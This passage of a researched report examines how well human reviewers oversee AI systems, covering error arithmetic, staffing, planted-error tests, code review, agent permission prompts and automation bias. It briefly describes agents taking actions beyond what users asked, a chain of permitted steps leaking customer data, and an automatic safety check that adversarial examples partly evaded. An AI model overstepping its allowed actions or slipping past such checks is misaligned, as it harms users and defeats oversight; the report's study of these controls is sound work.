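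1. *Causal power*: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this test, as does a process that ignores the reviewer's objections.
2. *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
3. *Self-control*: the person can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles that rarely need help.
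4. *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk. An HR manager who must both fill posts with the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings may have conflicting aims.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so the conditions are more useful for finding weaknesses than for setting a pass mark.

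Measures that help meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Reviewers who must explain every override may stay attentive, but they may also learn that agreeing with the AI saves paperwork. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to notice the evidence that supports it. They can avoid this by judging the case before they see the answer, but then they do most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

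Human review also depends on how much time reviewers have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many first tried to check every answer, as many organisations promise their customers they will, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were small design workshops and don't show which approach catches more errors.

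### The errors left after review

Review removes some errors and adds others. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects (the detection rate), and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes (the false override rate). The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer did not correct and the correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changed.

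Error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 cases a day and gets 4% of them wrong. A person reviews every case, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. This leaves 200 of the original 400 errors and adds 96 new ones from the 9,600 correct outputs. Review therefore reduces the total from 400 errors to 296, or by about a quarter.

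Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. That means *ed* must exceed (1 − *e*)*f*, which rearranges to:

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At a 4% error rate the right-hand side is 24, and the reviewer in the example exceeds it with a ratio of 50. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the right-hand side rises to 99. A reviewer with a false override rate of 1% would then have to catch 99% of the errors to correct as many as they introduce. If they still caught only half, they would increase the errors from 100 a day to 149. A more accurate AI produces more correct outputs that a reviewer can wrongly override, so the reviewer has to be more careful about intervening.

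Counting errors equally makes sense only if they do equal harm. If a missed error costs *M* and a false override costs *F*, review pays when:

*d*/*f* > ((1 − *e*)/*e*) × (*F*/*M*)

Suppose the AI in the 1% case is looking for bleeding in the brain, its errors are missed bleeds, and each one does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary second scan. The reviewer then needs to catch only about 5% of the errors to break even. A reviewer who catches 50% reduces the harm from 2,000 units to 1,099, even though the total number of errors rises. Harm can also rise while the number of errors falls. At the original 4% error rate, if a false override did five times as much harm as a missed error, the same reviewer would raise the total harm from 400 units to 680. An organisation therefore can't say whether review helps until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is, and the people affected may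 weigh the mistakes differently.

Telling reviewers to be stricter doesn't reliably reduce errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a theory that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. A reviewer's sensitivity is Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where *d* is the share of errors detected, *f* is the share of correct outputs wrongly changed, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer with rates of 50% and 1% has a sensitivity of 2.33. If a manager demands more vigilance and this reviewer starts to change 5% of correct outputs, the detection rate rises to about 75% at the same sensitivity. The reviewer then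 misses only about 100 of the 400 errors but spoils 480 correct outputs, which leaves about 580 errors. Better information or training could improve both rates at once, whereas pressure mostly improves one and worsens the other.

*e* and *d* are also linked, which the formula does not show. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested how well people could spot false matches made by commercial face recognition software. Stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to spot. Human review still reduced errors significantly under a range of settings, even with untrained reviewers. Detection also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a company's old detection rate may not hold after it changes supplier.

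### Staffing the review

Reviewing 10,000 cases a day at three minutes each takes 500 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases can handle 120, so an organisation would need 84 reviewers. With ten reviewers, it would have 60 hours a day, or 21.6 seconds per case. At either staffing level, the organisation could truthfully tell a regulator that a person reviews every decision. Time per case can also matter in court, as in the litigation over claim denials by the US health insurer Cigna.

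Ten reviewers could instead spend the full three minutes on each of 1,200 cases, or 12% of the total. If they choose those cases at random, they will see about 48 of the 400 errors, fix 24 and wrongly change about 12 correct outputs. That leaves 388 errors, only 12 fewer than with no review, though the sample would show how often the AI is wrong.

If flagging software chooses the 1,200 cases and catches 320 of the 400 errors, the ten reviewers fix 160 of them and spoil about nine correct outputs, which leaves 249 errors. That is fewer than the 296 left by the 84 people who checked everything, because the smaller team reviews far fewer correct outputs and so spoils fewer of them. The result depends on the software catching that many errors. The reviewers don't see the other 80, and if those all concern the same kind of applicant or patient, they will never find out. They should therefore spend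 some of their time checking a random sample of the unflagged cases.

The AI may also be good enough that checking each case takes more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to check an AI draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to sort out if the worker misses it. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 ÷ (600 − 10)).

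In the same model, a worker who knows the AI's true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves. As Lijo notes, the work gets faster, but errors get through at a constant rate until checking is no longer worthwhile. The model assumes that workers minimise total time, and real reviewers may behave differently. Managers still have a reason to make outputs easier to check, for example by linking each figure to its source, because the model predicts that this reduces both total time and the errors that get through.

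Lijo also calculates how much evidence would justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold, an organisation needs roughly three divided by that threshold in consecutive error-free audits. For a threshold of 0.85%, that means checking 352 drafts of the same kind of work and finding no errors.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate its detection rate by adding outputs it knows are wrong to the reviewers' ordinary queue. It leaves them unmarked and makes sure none can take effect. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%.

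Fifty planted errors is a small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72% (by the Wilson method, which suits proportions from small samples). In the 10,000-case example, with the other rates unchanged, between 208 and 312 errors could remain after review. Planting 200 errors and catching 120 would narrow the interval to between 53% and 67%. Individual reviewers may see only a handful of planted errors, so scores of 0% or 100% will be common. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds half a catch to the number caught and one to the number planted, so a reviewer who catches five out of five scores 92% instead of 100%.

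To measure the false override rate, someone must recheck correct outputs and count how many the reviewers changed, because planted errors can't be used to measure it. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If they had changed every output they objected to, review at those rates would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18% of the time. But they often recognised a problem without revising their own ratings, so a test should record what reviewers did as well as what they noticed.

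The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Absurd mistakes are easy to spot, so a test that uses them will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more closely than usual. Old errors that reached customers are good test cases because someone has already missed them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends similar tests for people who approve agents' actions, along with records of response times and overrides like those IMDA suggests. If approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation claims.

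### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies have faced the problem of staffing human review early, because AI writes code much faster than people can read it. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of the increase. The study's main estimate is that adopting and using the tools raised a developer's output about 1.5 times.

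The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. As human review declined, automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

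Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost human review had not been catching serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the measure misses undiscovered security holes, faults fixed by other means and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other firms may fare differently.

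Even reviewers who do look at the work can change how they review it over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best. But they did not directly measure code quality, and if the agents' code improved, it would be sensible to approve more of it with less checking.

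Human review seems to have declined most steeply where people run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. For people operating fleets of agents, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

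Many reviewers now use AI to help them cope. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to review. The second group is in effect reviewing only the cases AI flags, so other changes may get no human attention, even though a person's name is on the approval.

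### Approving what agents do

An agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money can ask permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are paying attention. The reviewer in the 10,000-case example, who catches half of all errors, changes 296 outputs and so approves 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of cases at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about 3% of the errors.

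Anthropic therefore ran a planted-error test. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if it runs longer without interruption. Its announcement doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands, so the break-even formula can't be applied.

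*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action before it ran blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. At those rates, review prevents more mistakes than it causes only if more than about 9% of an agent's actions are excessive. In the experiment, 39% were. If only 1% were excessive, most of the actions these users blocked would be necessary ones, although blocking a single disclosure of private messages might be worth many small delays.

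Yan also tested whether standing rules would help. Some participants decided in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action.

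Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Some users turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more freedom.

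Even an attentive user can miss the combined effect of a series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases in which every step is allowed but the combination is not. An agent might read a customer list, save a summary and email it to a supplier. A user who approves the email without seeing that the summary came from the customer list has no reason to object.

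### Limits, automatic stops and sampling

Because of these problems, developers are replacing approval of each action with controls that don't need constant human attention. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its coding agent's plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It should never waive its limits on some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

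This moves human judgement from individual actions to the rules for what the agent may access, how much it can spend and what should make it stop. A spending limit applies equally to the first purchase and the five-hundredth, while a tired user may check later purchases less carefully. But a badly written rule causes the same mistake every time it applies, and automatic checks miss some of the actions they should catch. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and after improvements the check still missed 7% of them. Those attacks were designed to defeat the check, so the figure doesn't predict how often it fails in ordinary use.

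Automated reviewers can also rely too heavily on the work they check. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs that another AI had drafted. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

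People can check whether the limits and checks work by reviewing a random sample of completed tasks. A reviewer has time to follow each sampled task from beginning to end and see how the steps fit together. If the reviewer finds no serious errors in about 300 tasks, the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%, provided the reviewer would have recognised them. Irreversible actions still need a hard limit or a person's approval beforehand, because sampling happens after the task is done. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the estimate no longer applies, because the sampled tasks came from the old system.

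## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Most of the evidence on detection rates comes from experiments. Some researchers plant wrong AI advice and count how often people correct it. Others compare people's decisions with and without AI advice, which shows whether the advice helped but not how many errors people caught.

### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

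Before that, 528 members of the public had played applicants. They added up short rows of numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game played for money. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict applicants' performance from details such as age, education and income. One version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" version left those two details out.

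Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more when the chosen applicants did well. About a third worked without AI, a third saw ratings from the fair version and a third saw ratings from the discriminatory version.

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two applicants at random. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

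The AI's advice still affected who was chosen. Men working without AI tended to favour female applicants, but men using the discriminatory AI favoured male ones. Italian participants had no bias against Italian applicants until they used the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove German participants' preference for German applicants.

The professionals did not choose well either. Without AI, those in human resources picked applicants who solved 59 sums on average, about the same as if they had picked at random. With either AI, the average was 60. If they had always followed the AI, the average would have been 65 with the discriminatory one and 61 with the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so its advantage may be overstated.

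The experiment suggests that the professionals could not tell good advice from bad, but it doesn't give a detection rate because nobody labelled each recommendation right or wrong. By the error formula, a reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often reduces errors only if more than half of the outputs are wrong.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

A 2023 mammography experiment comes closer to measuring detection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was always right in the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but it was wrong in 12 of the other 40.

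| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Share of suggestions that must be wrong before review reduces errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The third column is effectively a detection rate. The last column applies the error formula to the other two, counting every wrong rating as equally bad. The least experienced group corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions but also made about a fifth of the right ones wrong, so their review would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong more than half the time.

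These figures don't carry over directly to hospitals. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the result. The study also had no round without AI suggestions, so some of the 12 cases may just have been hard.

An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop suggests that readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

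### Human and AI together against the better of the two

Organisations that add a human reviewer to an AI system usually expect the pair to do better than the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this expectation using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in more than 95% of the combined systems a person made the final decision.

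Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. The human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, all with the same design, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers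 are least able to catch an AI's errors on the tasks where it most outperforms them.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from the small minority of comparisons that also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

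Both results are averages over very different tasks. Employers often care whether people working with AI do better than people alone, but for oversight it matters more whether they do better than the AI alone. If they do worse than the AI, the people's changes lowered performance overall on the experiment's measure.

### Reviewing the advice of language models

Language models give fluent explanations, which could make their errors easier or harder to spot. In one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases using ordinary reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

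A second trial involved 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

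Other trials have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, as well as signs that the gains may be larger when physicians have training or a workflow built around the tool. The study's own test, which gave suggestions by voice during a simulated consultation, again showed a sign of overreliance.

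In hiring, people can follow biased advice far more closely than the Joint Research Centre's participants did. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose from the different groups at equal rates. Neither 55% nor 90% is a general rate of agreement, because the applicants, the incentives and the form of the advice all differed. An organisation therefore has to measure its own reviewers' detection rate.

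### A recruitment platform where people improved on the AI

Results from people doing their normal jobs are rarer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. They typically contacted about 20 candidates.

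Kaya and Bogers measured gender bias by dividing women's selection rate by men's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower one means women were under-represented. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who looked at it and then searched.

Most of the improvement came from the candidates recruiters found for themselves after reading the AI's list. Those candidates had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the ones recruiters picked from the AI's recommendations. A recruiter who could only accept or reject the AI's suggestions could not have added the women it left out.

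The recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to how difficult the vacancy looked, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratio measures balance and can't show whether the recruiters chose better candidates, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Another limitation is that Kaya works for Jobindex. Even so, the study covers more than two years of real work, and the recruiters consistently made the AI's selection less unequal. Jobindex had hidden names, photos and gender from them, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants knew each applicant's gender and nationality.

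### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. The same review finds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Some of this effect is not specific to AI. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

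*Selective agreement* means accepting advice that suits one's own preferences and questioning the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition. In their own experiment, participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and AI advice did not consistently change this tendency. A recruiter who distrusts applicants with career gaps may correct every ranking that seems too generous to them and leave alone every one that is too harsh, yet look diligent because the log shows many overrides.

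Rare errors are harder to find because people miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Lijo notes that his experiment doesn't measure this human weakness, because an AI model did the checking. Most experiments on people don't measure it well either, because they save time by planting errors in a quarter or half of the cases. A reviewer who handles 120 cases a day from a system with a 1% error rate sees about one error a day, and may go weeks without learning whether they caught it.

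Lack of time reduces scrutiny, and the Jobindex data suggest that scrutiny matters. When recruiters searched without the AI, the ratio was 0.69 among candidates whose entries they saw and 0.81 among those they decided to contact. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratios fluctuated over the year. The mammography readers had no such instruction, but their average reading times still fell as the experiment went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study.

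*Lack of authority* can stop reviewers from correcting an error they have noticed. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A junior bank employee has little to gain from disagreeing with a lending model that managers are pleased with.

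*Lost skill* takes longer to appear. Sánchez reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain the drop, and no other study in the review measured this directly. If the effect is real, using AI makes doctors worse at catching its mistakes, which hospitals rely on them to do.

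### Assumptions behind oversight rules

The EDPS's 2025 paper describes mistaken assumptions that organisations and lawmakers make about human oversight, including two about the technology. One is that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The other is that a system will hand over to a person when it can't handle a situation. Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British GP service, sometimes missed signs of a heart attack, and a system that doesn't detect a problem won't refer it to a person.

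Organisations also assume that automated advice does not affect reviewers' judgement, which the mammography results contradict. Another assumption is that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it. In Durham, England, police officers had the final say on whether a suspect went to custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the risk score of a tool called HART. The EDPS thinks organisations should presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Organisations also assume that reviewers have the authority to disagree, but Ofqual's advisory group did not have that authority.

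The EDPS also questions the belief that a person and a machine together work better than either alone. Boeing expected the automatic stabiliser control on its 737 MAX to handle routine adjustments and the pilots to handle everything else. The pilots had too little training and information to override it in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed. The meta-analyses support the EDPS on average, although in bird identification the combination did work better than either alone.

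### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed or controversial systems look acceptable, and agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. The policies also shift blame, he argues, from the agency and the vendor to the front-line employee who approved the output.

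Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence before the agency could adopt the system.

One American example in Sánchez's review is a commercial model that hundreds of hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside test across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been reviewing its alerts throughout, but they saw only one at a time and could not judge the model's overall performance.

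The second system chose patients for extra care, using past spending as a measure of illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse checking patients' scores one at a time could not have found this fault.

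Jobindex and MASAI are both evidence against the first half of Green's argument, at least in its general form. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening by radiologists working with AI. Radiologists working with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial shows that radiologists and AI worked well together, but because no group was screened by AI alone, it doesn't show how many AI errors the radiologists caught.

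Sánchez suggests that assisted screening worked better than assisted diagnosis because its outputs are easier to check. In screening, the AI marks a region of an image, and the radiologist can look there. A written diagnosis takes almost as much work to check as to produce. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the finding that people defer more to AI when its outputs are hard to verify.

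The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test, since it depends on what an agency would have done without the promise of a reviewer. Under Kupor's guidance on federal hiring, a promise of independent review can move a CV-ranking tool out of the tier that requires an impact assessment, which at least shows how this could happen. Green's remedy holds up better than his diagnosis, because people can sometimes oversee an AI well, and the convincing examples are the ones where somebody measured the result.

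### Designs that might raise detection

Feedback could help reviewers catch more errors, because they can't improve if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases. At Jobindex, candidates can respond positively or negatively to the jobs that recruiters send them, and the gender balance of candidates chosen with the AI's help improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters gradually learned the strengths and weaknesses of the AI's list, but they had no comparison that could separate learning from other changes.

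The evidence for training reviewers is weaker than the popularity of such training suggests. The AI-trained physicians still followed planted errors. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations, but most of the bias remained.

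Sánchez favours having clinicians form a view before they see the AI's output, then treat that output as one more piece of evidence, but presents this as a concept rather than a tested method. At Jobindex, results were best when recruiters did the reverse and read the AI's list before searching themselves. Perhaps the order matters less than whether the person does some independent work.

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people who work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in the newer studies of generative AI, people gained more from the system when it gave explanations. This doesn't mean that they caught more errors, because if an AI is usually right, a persuasive explanation can raise average performance by making people agree with it more often, including when it is wrong. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants saw ratings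 for each of an applicant's characteristics but did no better than those without AI.

In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, but it suggests giving reviewers a part of the decision where they have an advantage, rather than having them repeat the AI's work and compare answers.

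### When the system is better than its reviewer

In some fields, human reviewers are now less accurate than the AI. In June 2025, King and Nori reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while experienced physicians solved about 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the comparison used only 21 physicians, all generalists, who had to work without textbooks or colleagues.

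Microsoft AI's October 2026 study, described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, let physicians use reference materials. They solved 36% of the very hard cases, and the AI solved 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians solved 47% and the AI 80%. The cases were simulated, and a generalist would normally refer the hardest ones to a specialist. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports a similar lead for AI in an April 2026 study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital.

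Suppose one of the generalists reviewed the AI's answers to 100 of the very hard cases. The AI would get 17 wrong. If the physician was equally likely to solve the cases the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, and always replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own, they would correct about six of the 17 errors but introduce new errors in about 53 of the other 83 cases.

A physician can still help by reviewing an AI's answer when checking it is easier than working it out. Few people could diagnose a rare disease themselves, but many could see that the AI had relied on another patient's blood test.

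Reviewers may also know things the system doesn't. A patient may tell a doctor that they stopped taking their tablets, or a benefits officer may learn of hardship that appears in no document. But organisations should be wary of relying on a general claim that reviewers know more. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they judged individual cases better than an AI could, but the participants in the experiment chose no better than chance. A useful test is whether the reviewer can name the fact the system lacked.

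Some decisions also depend on values, so greater accuracy alone can't settle them. An AI may correctly diagnose cancer, but the patient may still prefer comfort to another operation. A bank has to decide how many good borrowers it will turn away to avoid one bad loan. For most of these choices, an organisation does better to set a policy in advance than to leave the decision to whichever reviewer gets the case.

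A person can refuse to carry out an AI's decision without being better than the AI at making it. For example, a doctor can decline to start a dangerous treatment until someone has checked the AI's evidence, even if the AI is usually right. Refusing delays treatment and will often prove unnecessary. If the hospital wants doctors to refuse when it matters, it can't punish them each time the AI turns out to have been correct.

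## When human review takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions

European data protection law applies extra rules to decisions made by software alone, but not to those in which a person plays a real part. An organisation can therefore change its legal position by adding a reviewer, regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much that reviewer must do.

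### Article 22 and the incentive to add a reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

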